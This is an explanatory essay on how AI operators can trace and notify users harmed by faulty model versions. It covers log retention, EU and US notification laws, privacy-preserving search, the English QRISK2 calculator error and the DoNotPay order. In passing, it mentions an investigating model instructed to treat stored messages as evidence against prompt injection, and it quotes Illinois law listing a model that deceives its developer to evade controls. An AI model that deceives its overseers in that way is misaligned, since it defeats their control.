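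Many chatbots can be used without an account. The operator may then have only a user's internet address, which several people can share and which may change, or a cookie, a small file that lets the operator recognise a returning browser. The operator can show a notice when the same browser comes back, but it cannot reach someone who asked one question and never returned. Requiring everyone to register would solve this, but the operator would then collect the identities of people who may have had good reason to stay anonymous, such as those asking about an illness.

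Often two companies each hold half of the information. When the bank's assistant runs on another company's model, that provider knows which version answered each request but sees only the bank as its customer. The bank knows who its customers are but may not have noticed that the version changed. They can put the two halves together in three moves:

- The provider sends the bank the identifiers of all requests that the faulty version answered.
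- The bank matches these identifiers with its own records to find the customers and their conversations.
- The bank tests the answers, because only it knows which loans carry a fee.

The exchange fails if either company has deleted its half of the records or if they never shared an identifier. Contracts should cover both beforehand, as well as how soon the provider has to send the list. If the bank runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it must do all the tracing itself.

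### The EU's logging rules

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. A July 2026 amendment postponed this requirement, but a marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change of substance to the articles on logging. According to the amendment's recitals, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly.

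The Act mostly leaves open what the logs must contain. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the legal text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system in use. The Act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. The article does not expressly require logs to include the system's version identifier or its answer.

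Technical standards could fill in the details, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems appeared that month. It covers quality management, and the others are still in development.

The Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both rules apply unless other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. Financial institutions must keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so they may have to keep them for longer.

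Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. Several years after a fault, a regulator could therefore still find out how the system worked, even if the records of whom it served were gone. Authorities can demand access to logs that still exist, but these articles do not give users that right.

Most cases in this field would fall outside these rules. A general chatbot, or a bank assistant that only explains loan terms, is usually not a high-risk system, so the six-month minimum does not apply to it. Whether the company keeps the logs long enough to trace the affected users then depends on its own policy and on data protection law, which limits how long it may keep personal data.

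### How long to keep conversations

Six months of records would have been enough for Anthropic's two incidents, since the company explained both within about seven weeks of the first fault. That is short for a wrong answer about a pension or a tax return, where the loss may appear years later. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen describes the six months as a legal baseline for planning retention. An operator that gives long-term financial advice has good reason to keep records longer.

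Longer retention also increases the harm from a leak. Stored conversations contain diagnoses, family quarrels and business secrets, which a thief could steal or an employee could read out of curiosity. Removing names is weak protection. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* points out that unusual wording can identify a writer, and concludes that companies must rely on restricting access and storing less. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines a related risk, that a language model can work out personal characteristics from ChatGPT conversations even after names are removed.

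These drawbacks affect every user, while tracing helps only those a fault reaches, which is a reason not to keep every full conversation for years in case one matters. But an operator can keep different fields for different periods. A record of only the account, time, request identifier and version reveals very little about a person's life, and it is enough to list the users exposed to a faulty version long after the text has been deleted. The operator can delete conversations after a few months, or later for subjects such as loans or medicines, where losses emerge slowly. It could then no longer tell who got a wrong answer, but it could still write to everyone who might have.

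The operator should also be ready to stop deleting conversations as soon as it suspects a fault. For example, Anthropic's lower effort setting was in place from 4 March to 7 April 2026. An operator that deleted conversations after 30 days would have lost the first four days of that period if it had stopped deletion on 7 April. If it had waited until 20 April, when Anthropic resolved the last of its three problems, it would have lost the first 17 days, half of the period. The pause should cover only conversations from the suspect version and period, and should end when the tracing does.

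### Searching conversations without reading them

Engineers may be unable to see records even when a company has stored them. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's admission that its privacy controls hampered the 2025 investigation by limiting when engineers could see conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. This kept engineers from the examples they needed to reproduce the bugs. Anthropic promised better tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, and several existing methods suggest what such tools could do.

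*Clio* (2024) presents a system for studying how people use Claude without having staff read their chats. One model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar conversations, and a model summarizes each group. The system also discards groups below a minimum size, for instance 50 chats, according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries. Finally, another model scores each summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5.

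An operator could use this to notice that many customers had suddenly started asking about unexpected fees. But the minimum group size makes it harder to find faults that are rare and serious. If an assistant told ten people to stop taking their tablets, their conversations might form a group of ten, which the system would discard as too small.

*Clio*'s safeguards depend on models following their instructions, and *Urania* (2025) calls them heuristic for that reason. It replaces them with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can influence the published result. For a method *M*, any two collections *D* and *D′* that differ in one conversation, and any set *S* of possible results, the limit is

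$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

where δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, including your conversation can make any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from that allowance, so the result reveals almost nothing about you. To publish a count under this limit, software typically adds random noise, which at ε = 0.1 shifts the number by about ten on average. The bank's 250 wrong answers might appear as 243 or 261, accurate enough to decide how many staff the repair needs.

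*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies *Urania* to conversations with Google's Nano Banana image tool. The researchers could not view the conversations. Instead, the system answered multiple-choice questions about each one and released only differentially private totals. An operator could use the same method to estimate in how many conversations the assistant had said that early repayment was free. It would need another method to identify the affected customers, because whether someone was affected depends entirely on that person's conversation, which differential privacy conceals.

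One partial solution is to have a model search saved conversations without showing them to the provider. In *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), a user reports that a confidential reference has turned up in a request to an unfamiliar address, and the provider asks a model to investigate. The model reads that user's saved conversations inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer designed so that even the company running the machine can't see in. It then sends the provider an answer without the messages. It has instructions to search only that user's conversations, leave out private details the answer does not need, and guard against prompt injection by treating the saved messages as evidence, never as instructions.

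This example concerns one user who had asked for help. An operator could extend the idea by running its classifier in such an environment over every conversation in the exposure window and releasing only the list of accounts that should receive a notice. That list could still reveal private information. For example, a list of people who got bad advice about HIV medicine would show who had asked about it. The operator could keep the list from staff by sending the notices automatically from inside the environment. But mistakes would be harder to catch, because the reviewers who normally check a classifier's flags could not read the conversations either.

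The operator can get around this by asking users. It can tell everyone exposed what went wrong, offer a button that checks their own history for the faulty answer, and ask permission for a person to read the conversation where the result is unclear. Some users will ignore the message, and those who have deleted their history will have nothing to check. But the people who respond decide who reads their conversations, and they can report what they did after reading the answer, which no log contains.

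## Recalculating old advice: the English heart-risk calculator error

In 2016 England's health service had to find and advise about 270,000 people whose medical records might contain a wrong score. QRISK2, the calculator that produced the scores, estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. Family doctors (GPs) use the result when deciding whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The version built into SystmOne, a medical records system made by the company TPP, had been giving some patients wrong scores since 2009.

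QRISK2 is conventional software, a fixed formula that always gives the same score for the same data. TPP corrected it instead of rolling it back, since the errors seem to have been there almost from the start. But repairing it raised the same problem as repairing a faulty AI model, because by then wrong scores had led some patients to take a statin for years and others to go without one.

### Which scores were wrong

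QRISK2 appeared in 2008 and takes account of ethnic origin and several illnesses, including type 2 diabetes and rheumatoid arthritis, according to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms to estimate future risk*. A GP can type these details in or let SystmOne fill them in from the patient's record, which stores each diagnosis as a code. QRISK2 used a set of codes called Read 2 and SystmOne used another, CTV3, so TPP had to match the codes in one set to those in the other. TPP told Digital Health that it had made mistakes in this mapping and that some codes were missing (*QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*, 2016). An illness in the record could therefore fail to reach the formula.

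The mapping errors affected only automatically filled fields. *In full*, an article in the GP magazine Pulse, reproduces the letter in which NHS England, the body that runs the health service, explained the fault to practices. If a doctor had cleared the fields and entered the data by hand, the errors did not affect the score. The online version of QRISK2 was also unaffected. But the errors did affect the searches that practices ran to find high-risk patients, so some people may never have received an invitation to discuss their risk.

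A peer-reviewed study had validated the formula, but only on the assumption that the input data were correct. Thomas and Thimbleby (2018), in *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, point out that the published code labels its inputs with undocumented abbreviations such as "fhcvd" and does not check their values. They find it unsurprising that a mix-up went unnoticed.

Typing the data in by hand has its own risks. When Thomas and Thimbleby tried QRISK2 in 2016, it accepted a number with two decimal points without a warning. Ardens, which makes templates for GPs' software, still prefers manual entry for QRISK3, QRISK2's successor. It cites the 2016 incident as a reason not to build a version that reads patients' records, and sends doctors to the online calculator with a warning to enter the data carefully.

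### Stopping and correcting the calculator

GPs learned the scale of the problem on 29 April 2016, but the calculator stayed in use for about two more weeks. TPP then disabled it on the orders of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and a message directed doctors to the online version. Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reported that, according to GP leaders, pop-up alerts had already warned of possible inaccuracy for some months. TPP said it had responded immediately. Pulse also reported that the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had ordered NHS bodies to pause new contracts with the company until it resolved the issue.

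TPP created new code mappings with help from the MHRA and the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), the national body for health data. After an external validation of the tool, the MHRA (2016) announced on 9 June that the problem was fixed.

The list of patients took longer to settle. The first lists covered only scores given since October 2015 and named about 20 patients for each partner in a practice, according to Pulse. Later lists went back to 2009. In June TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. By 2017 the figure was closer to 300,000.

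### Why the regulator called the risk low

The MHRA described the overall risk to the affected patients as low. A wrong score does little harm unless it changes a decision. NICE, which writes England's treatment guidelines, recommends offering statins to people whose ten-year risk exceeds 10% if lifestyle changes have not worked or are unsuitable. An error that turns 11% into 9% would change that advice, while one that turns 14% into 12% would not. Tests suggested that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small, and TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need another appointment because the error had moved them across a threshold.

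At least one practice found more than a handful of patients. Kings Medical Practice's *QRISK is back and working!* (2016) reported 47 with supposedly normal scores who should have received advice about starting statins, and another 89 who should have been on statins whatever their score, because of other conditions. One practice can't represent all 2,600 practices, and some of the 47 patients may have crossed the threshold because they had got older, since the new scores used current data. TPP could have been right that the error itself moved few patients across a threshold, even though the lists were long.

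A low average risk can still mean serious harm to some people. Suppose that 3,000 of the 270,000 patients had a true ten-year risk of 20% but went without a statin for five years after their recorded score came out too low. Doctors in Britain were then starting statins in only about a third of patients with a recorded score of 20%, so a correct score would have led to treatment for perhaps 1,000 of the 3,000. Without statins, about 100 of those 1,000 would have a heart attack or stroke within the five years. If statins prevent a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, the error would have caused about 25. That is one for every 11,000 affected patients, which a regulator could fairly call a low risk. The 3,000 and the quarter are assumptions, because nobody has published the real numbers.

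### Ranking patients by treatment threshold

TPP recalculated the scores with the corrected tool and gave practices reports that sorted patients into four groups. NHS England's clinical directors recommended reviewing them in this order:

| Priority | Treatment in 2016 | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or any score if the patient has a condition that calls for statins anyway |
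| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | Between 10% and 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, but no drugs for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

A 20% risk was NICE's threshold for statins until 2014, and in 2016 it was still the threshold for treating mildly raised blood pressure with drugs. People with untreated high blood pressure and a risk of at least 20% came last. Any of them who were not taking a statin also met the conditions for the top priority, so the last row added only people who already had some protection from a statin.

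Suppose a woman had her risk calculated in 2013. SystmOne did not pass on the code for her rheumatoid arthritis, so her score came out as 8% instead of 11%. In June 2016 the corrected calculator gives her 13%, partly because she is three years older. She takes no statin, so she has priority 2. Her GP checks her record, phones her or calls her in, and explains the error. The GP then suggests changes to her diet and exercise and, if those are not enough, offers a statin.

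Her doctor now knows how to treat her, but not how much treatment she missed because of the error. The threshold for a statin was 20% in 2013, so even the correct score of 11% would not have led to a prescription. The error made a difference only after NICE lowered the threshold in 2014, so she missed at most about two years of treatment. Working this out requires a second calculation with her data from 2013. NHS England told practices to base treatment on the new score alone, which was sensible for her care but would not be enough to assess a compensation claim.

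The ranking could also miss some of the patients the error had harmed most. Suppose a man with a falsely low score of 7% had a heart attack in 2015 and has taken a statin ever since. He is not in the untreated group, and his original score is too low for the group whose statins might be unnecessary. Unless he also has untreated high blood pressure, he is in none of the four groups. NHS England's letter required practices to tell everyone with a "clinically significant erroneous risk score", but a GP working only from the reports would have had no prompt to contact him.

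### Patients who had moved and what doctors told them

Many patients had changed doctors over seven years. If the new practice also used SystmOne, it took over the review. Otherwise, HSCIC traced the patient's current practice and sent it the patient's NHS number, old score and new score. HSCIC contacted these practices on 16 and 29 June 2016. Few AI operators could trace their users this way, because they have no national register that links a person to a current address.

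NHS England wanted doctors to tell patients that their score had been wrong, how this had happened, what it meant for their care and what they could do. It supplied template letters for inviting patients to an appointment. It expected a phone call to be enough for some patients and allowed practices to tell others at a later visit. Grant Ingrams, of the GPs' national committee, told Pulse that any patient whose treatment had changed because of the error would need a consultation. He did not think a doctor could simply write to tell someone they had been put on a drug because of a computer bug.

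The MHRA advised patients to keep taking their medicines in the meantime. This mattered because, as another GP pointed out, people who heard the calculator was faulty might stop their statins on their own, including those who needed them.

### The score that nobody could recalculate

For patients already on statins, even the corrected calculator could not by itself show whether they had needed the drug. Suppose a man scored 12% in 2015, started a statin and scores 8% in 2016. The original 12% may have been wrong, and he never needed the drug. Or it may have been right, and his score has fallen because the statin lowered his cholesterol, which is one of the calculator's inputs. To distinguish the two, his doctor would need to know what his score would be now if he had never taken the statin, but his current cholesterol reading already includes the drug's effect.

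If his record still contains the 2015 blood test, the doctor can enter the old data by hand and find out what the score should have been then. This would show whether the original advice was wrong, but not what his untreated score would have been in 2016, because his cholesterol, weight and blood pressure might have changed since 2015 even without the drug.

NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score, and to let them choose between staying on the statin and trying to do without it. Those who stopped could have their risk recalculated every year and restart if it rose above 10%. A break from the drug would let the doctor measure the patient's untreated cholesterol again, but a patient who had needed the statin all along would lack its protection during the break.

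Doctors also cannot tell whether a particular untreated patient would have stayed well if the calculator had been correct. In the invented example above, 300 people had a heart attack or stroke, about 25 of them because of the error. The other 275 or so would have had one anyway, and no blood test can tell the two groups apart. In May 2016, Ingrams had asked who would be responsible if a patient with an undetected high risk had a stroke, or if someone suffered side effects from an unnecessary statin, but NHS England did not answer this in its letter.

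### Paying doctors to do the reviews

In the summer of 2016, about half of the 2,500 affected practices had not opened the lists they had been sent, according to Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores*. Andrew Green of the GPs' committee agreed with NHS England that this would be "difficult to defend". His committee was also collecting evidence of the workload to claim money from TPP.

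The following year, practices could claim £6.50 for each affected patient, funded by TPP, under NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017). An average practice with 100 affected patients would get £650, and Pulse calculated a possible total of £1.95 million. The rate was the same whether a review took two minutes or led to several appointments. NHS England called the payment a contribution to practices' costs, and the scheme included no money for patients.

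To be paid, a practice had to review the records, tell patients about any new plan for their care and submit its claim by 31 May 2017. It then had until 31 October to start any treatment that patients needed. By then, a partner in the practice also had to sign a declaration stating how many patients had been assessed and how many needed a consultation. The declaration also had to confirm that the practice had contacted the patients who needed a consultation and begun their care plans. NHS England could audit the figures, and could reclaim the money if the declaration did not arrive.

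Making payment depend on a signed result was a reasonable response to unopened lists, but it came late. The final deadline fell 18 months after GPs had learned how large the problem was. Over those 18 months, an untreated patient with a ten-year risk of 20% has roughly a 3% chance of a heart attack or stroke.

### Results that remain unpublished

NHS England could have added up the declarations to find how many patients practices had assessed and how many had needed a consultation. Neither NHS England nor TPP appears to have published those totals, the number of practices that took part or the amount TPP paid. NHS Digital's *GP Contract Services, England, 2017-18* lists the extra services for which NHS Digital released data that year, and the QRISK2 programme is not among them.

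Other figures may never have existed. The declaration did not cover how many patients had started or stopped a statin, how many had not responded, or how many had suffered a heart attack, a stroke or side effects after a wrong score. Researchers could still estimate some of this from medical records by recalculating the old scores and comparing patients whom the error moved across a threshold with similar patients whose scores were right. No such study seems to have appeared. The last public figure on the progress of the reviews appears to be from summer 2016, when half of the practices had yet to open their lists.

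## Who must be told, and under which laws

After the QRISK2 error, TPP dealt with the regulator, practices received lists of patients, and doctors spoke to those patients. Separate legal duties may require a company to report a fault to an authority, warn the businesses that use its system, or tell the people who received the wrong answers. Laws written specifically for AI almost entirely concern notice to authorities and businesses. Most duties to tell individuals come from older fields of law, such as data protection and product safety, and cover only some kinds of error.

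Suppose a chatbot tells users for three days that they can safely take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The combination can cause serious bleeding. The operator then restores the previous version. No data has leaked, and nobody has attacked the system. The chatbot could be a general assistant or an app its maker sells for managing medicines. The table shows what the main laws require and whether they would apply.

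| Law | Trigger | Who must hear, and when | Penalty | Does it cover the warfarin error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | High-risk system breaks the Act's rules | Distributors and deployers; authorities immediately if there is a risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Medicine app only, from August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Authority, within 15 days at most | National penalties, or up to €15 million or 3% from the AI Office | No |
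| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office, without undue delay | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Probably, if someone came to serious harm |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | State emergency office, 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No |
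| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | Emergency agency and attorney general, 72 hours | Civil penalties | No |
| GDPR, Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk is unlikely | Authority, 72 hours | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover | No |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Breach likely to cause a high risk | Affected people, without undue delay | Same as Article 33 | No |
| US state breach laws | Unauthorised access to listed kinds of data | Affected residents; 30 days in California and New York | Varies by state | No |
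| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Dangerous consumer product | Authority immediately; consumers without undue delay | Set by each country | Uncertain |
| EU medical device law | Correction to prevent serious harm | Authority; users without delay | Set by each country | Medicine app only |
| US medical device law | Correction to reduce a health risk | Regulator, 10 working days; patients if it orders this | Fines, seizure or court orders | Medicine app only |
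| Australian financial advice law | Significant breach that probably cost a client money | Client, 30 days | Civil penalties | No |
| UK Consumer Duty | Foreseeable harm to retail customers | Customers as needed, no fixed deadline | Unlimited fines | No |

### The EU AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers and importers. A pharmacy chain that ran the medicine app on its own website would therefore hear about the fault, but the article does not require the provider or the chain to tell the chain's customers.

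Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The outer limit is 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident (European Commission, *Article 73*). This falls to ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first if it follows up with a full one. Deployers must alert the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under the Commission's draft guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

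Until the provider has informed the authorities, Article 73 also bars it from investigating in a way that alters the system and could hinder a later evaluation of the causes. An engineer who overwrites the faulty version while looking for the bug might break this rule, so the operator should save a complete copy first.

Neither article requires notice to users, but an authority can order it. The EU's general rules on market surveillance let authorities make a company alert the end users at risk. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give the AI Office the same power. The Office is part of the Commission, and its powers mainly cover systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. It can fine a company that ignores an order up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

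Such an order could easily come too late. If the provider takes its full 15 days to report and the authority takes its full seven days to respond, users might hear on day 22. By then, if half of the remaining users act on the advice every three days, as assumed earlier, more than 99% of those who were going to act on it would already have done so.

The amendments postponed Article 20, like the logging rules, to December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They redirected some Article 73 incident reports to the AI Office but did not postpone the article, so it has formally applied since August 2026. However, Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the 2027 and 2028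 dates for incident reporting too, which is the more sensible reading.

The general assistant in the warfarin case is not a high-risk system, so neither article covers it. The medicine app would be high-risk if device law required an outside body to assess it. Even then, Article 73 requires reports on medical devices only for violations of fundamental rights, and injuries are reported under device law.

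The developer of the model behind the assistant may still have to report the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the AI Office. If the advice put someone in hospital with a bleed, the developer would probably have to report it, but the patient might never learn what caused the bleed.

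The penalties also differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of a provider's main obligations, which include corrective action. Article 73 is not among the listed obligations, so each country sets its own penalty for failing to report an incident. But under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to the same maximum for breaking any applicable provision.

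### American state laws on frontier AI

California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Illinois adopted substantially the same core requirements as the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the Senate's version of SB 315, limits the term to four situations:

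- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Wrong advice about warfarin meets none of these three conditions, so it would almost certainly fall outside the law even if 60 people died.

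Illinois developers must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* confirms that the signed law kept both deadlines. New York developers also have 72 hours, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

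None of these reports goes to users. In Illinois, a user could not obtain one through a freedom-of-information request either, because the law exempts these reports. The state will start publishing anonymised information about incidents by January 2029. Individuals cannot sue under the New York law, according to the insurance publisher IRMI, or under the Illinois law, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50.

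### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to tell individuals, but only about data breaches. Under Article 33, the organisation responsible for the data has 72 hours to inform the supervisory authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that processes data on the organisation's behalf must alert the organisation without undue delay. Article 34 also requires the organisation to tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to tell them if, for example, it had encrypted the data. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

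The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The warfarin error doesn't qualify, because no security measure failed and no user data was lost or disclosed. A company may therefore have to tell a patient that it showed their prescription to a stranger, but not that it gave them dangerous advice about it. An AI agent that accidentally overwrote the list of medicines in a patient's file would come closer to qualifying, because the definition includes alteration.

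In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations report breaches to authorities only if they were likely to cause a high risk, and that the deadline be extended from 72 to 96 hours. The threshold for telling individuals would not change, so many breaches that are now reported only to authorities would no longer be reported to them either. This proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026.

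Every American state also has a breach law. These laws usually cover specified data, such as a name together with a social security or bank account number, and some include medical information. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify residents within 30 days. New York has the same limit and can fine a company up to $20 for each notice it fails to send, to a maximum of $250,000. Like the GDPR, these laws apply when data reaches the wrong person, even if no harm results, but they don't cover mistaken conclusions that people draw.

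### Product safety and medical devices

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a manufacturer that recalls a dangerous consumer product or issues a safety warning must directly notify every affected consumer it can identify. If it can't reach them all, it must spread the warning through its website, social media, shops or other suitable channels.

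It is uncertain whether this covers a chatbot. The regulation defines a product as an "item", which may come as part of a service, and the definition does not mention software. Recall rules are also written for dangerous objects that people still have. After a rollback the chatbot is safe again, but the user's belief that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin is still dangerous.

Medical device law fits the medicine app better. In the EU, a manufacturer that corrects a device to prevent serious harm must send the device's users a field safety notice without delay. Users include patients who operate a device themselves, so those who asked the app about warfarin should receive the notice. The maker of the general assistant does not have this duty, even if the assistant gave the same answer, because the maker did not intend it for treatment decisions.

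American manufacturers have ten working days to report a correction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if they made it to reduce a risk to health. In its recall guidance, the FDA also expects them to notify their direct customers. For a hospital scanner, this would be the hospital, but for an app that patients download, it could be the patients. If a device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, the FDA can order the manufacturer to notify patients as well.

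### Financial services

Australia has one of the most detailed duties to tell customers about an error. It applies to licensed firms that give retail clients personal financial advice, and a matching rule in credit law covers mortgage brokers. Section 912EA of the Corporations Act gives a firm 30 days to notify a client if it has reasonable grounds

- to believe that it has committed a significant breach of its obligations or another serious failure listed in the law, and
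- to suspect that the client has lost or will lose money as a result and could legally recover it.

The 30 days start when the firm knows of these circumstances or is reckless about them, so it can't gain time by ignoring obvious warnings. Section 912EB then requires it to start investigating within 30 days and to tell the client the result within ten days of finishing. If it owes the client money, it must take reasonable steps to pay within 30 days of the end of the investigation.

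In Britain, the Consumer Duty has applied to financial firms since 2023. If a firm learns from any source that it has caused its retail customers foreseeable harm, it must act in good faith to put things right, with redress where appropriate, even if no customer has complained. The Financial Conduct Authority enforces the rule, but customers cannot sue a firm merely for breaching it.

If the bank whose assistant was wrong about the £500 fee were British, it would probably have to contact the 40 customers who repaid early. In Australia, whether it had to would depend on what the assistant had said. A plain statement about a fee may not count as personal advice, so section 912EA might not apply. However, the Australian regulator, ASIC, expects every licensed financial firm and lender to repair such losses unprompted. ASIC's *Consumer remediation* (2022) explains that this is because customers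 very often do not know they have lost money and have no reasonable way of finding out. Most people who receive a wrong answer from a chatbot are in the same position.

### The DoNotPay notice

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already made one AI company, DoNotPay, write to its past users. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer", which drafted legal letters and documents for small claims. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired attorneys to check its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to pay $193,000.

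The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required the company to identify everyone who had first subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company had 180 days to email those whose addresses it held, and 30 days to email anyone it identified later. After a year it had to report, under penalty of perjury, how many customers it had found. These are sound rules for a notification campaign because they define the group, set a deadline and require the company to report the result.

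The notice itself was much less useful. The FTC had announced that it would warn subscribers about the limitations of the law-related features, but the text attached to the order mostly describes a dispute over advertising. It says the FTC believed DoNotPay lacked proof for its claim to operate like a human lawyer, and it includes a promise that the company will not repeat such claims without evidence. It doesn't warn that a letter or court document from the service might contain mistakes, or suggest having an old one checked. One member of the public had asked for clear disclaimers about inaccurate legal advice, but the FTC left the order unchanged.

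The notice also came late. A customer who joined in January 2021 might not have received it until July 2025, after the deadline to bring some small claims had passed.

### The case for a general duty to notify

Most of these laws would allow the operator of a general assistant to roll back the warfarin error and tell its users nothing. American injury law may go further. The American Law Institute's Restatement, an influential summary of judge-made law, recognises a duty to warn customers about dangers that a seller discovers after the sale. Courts in some states reject it, and lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot is a product. But its conditions provide a good basis for a general duty on AI operators, which one could argue for as follows:

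1. The operator knows, or should know, that its system gave people a particular wrong answer that could seriously harm them.
2. Those people probably do not know that the answer was wrong.
3. The operator can identify them, or at least reach them through the product.
4. They can do something useful with the information, such as stopping the ibuprofen, seeing a doctor or making a claim.
5. The likely benefit outweighs the cost and any harm the notice might do.
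6. Someone who has created a danger should warn the people exposed to it if a warning would do more good than harm.
7. The operator should therefore tell them.

There is good evidence that people do not notice the errors. Participants in persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues could hardly tell when a model was misinforming them. It is also widely accepted that someone who creates a danger should warn others about it. For example, a driver who spills oil on a road should warn other drivers, even if the spill was nobody's fault.

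Chatbot errors call for individual notice more than newspaper errors do. Newspapers print corrections without writing to every reader, but thousands of people read the same article, and any of them can spot a mistake and object in public. Often only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and if that person trusts it, only the operator is in a position to object.

### Objections to the duty

The most practical objection to a duty to notify users is that language models make mistakes all the time. If a service answers a billion questions a day and gets one in a thousand seriously wrong, it would have to send a million notices daily. It would be better to base the duty on what the operator knows than to limit it to faults introduced by a new version, because under that limit an operator that found its chatbot had always been wrong about warfarin would owe users nothing. Once an operator can describe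 a wrong answer precisely enough to search for it, it can notify the people who received it, whichever version they used.

Notices can also do harm by alarming people. Suppose a notice reaches 20,000 people who take warfarin, of whom 2,000 also take ibuprofen. Half of those 2,000 stop the ibuprofen, and each avoids a 0.2% risk of a serious bleed over the next month, which prevents two bleeds. But 1% of all the readers panic and stop their warfarin for a month, and the extra 0.3% risk of a stroke for each of these 200 people causes 0.6 strokes. On these invented figures the notice does more good than harm, but if more than about 3% of readers stopped their warfarin, the strokes it caused would outnumber the bleeds it prevented. Including the sentence "Keep taking your warfarin" could therefore determine whether the notice is worth sending.

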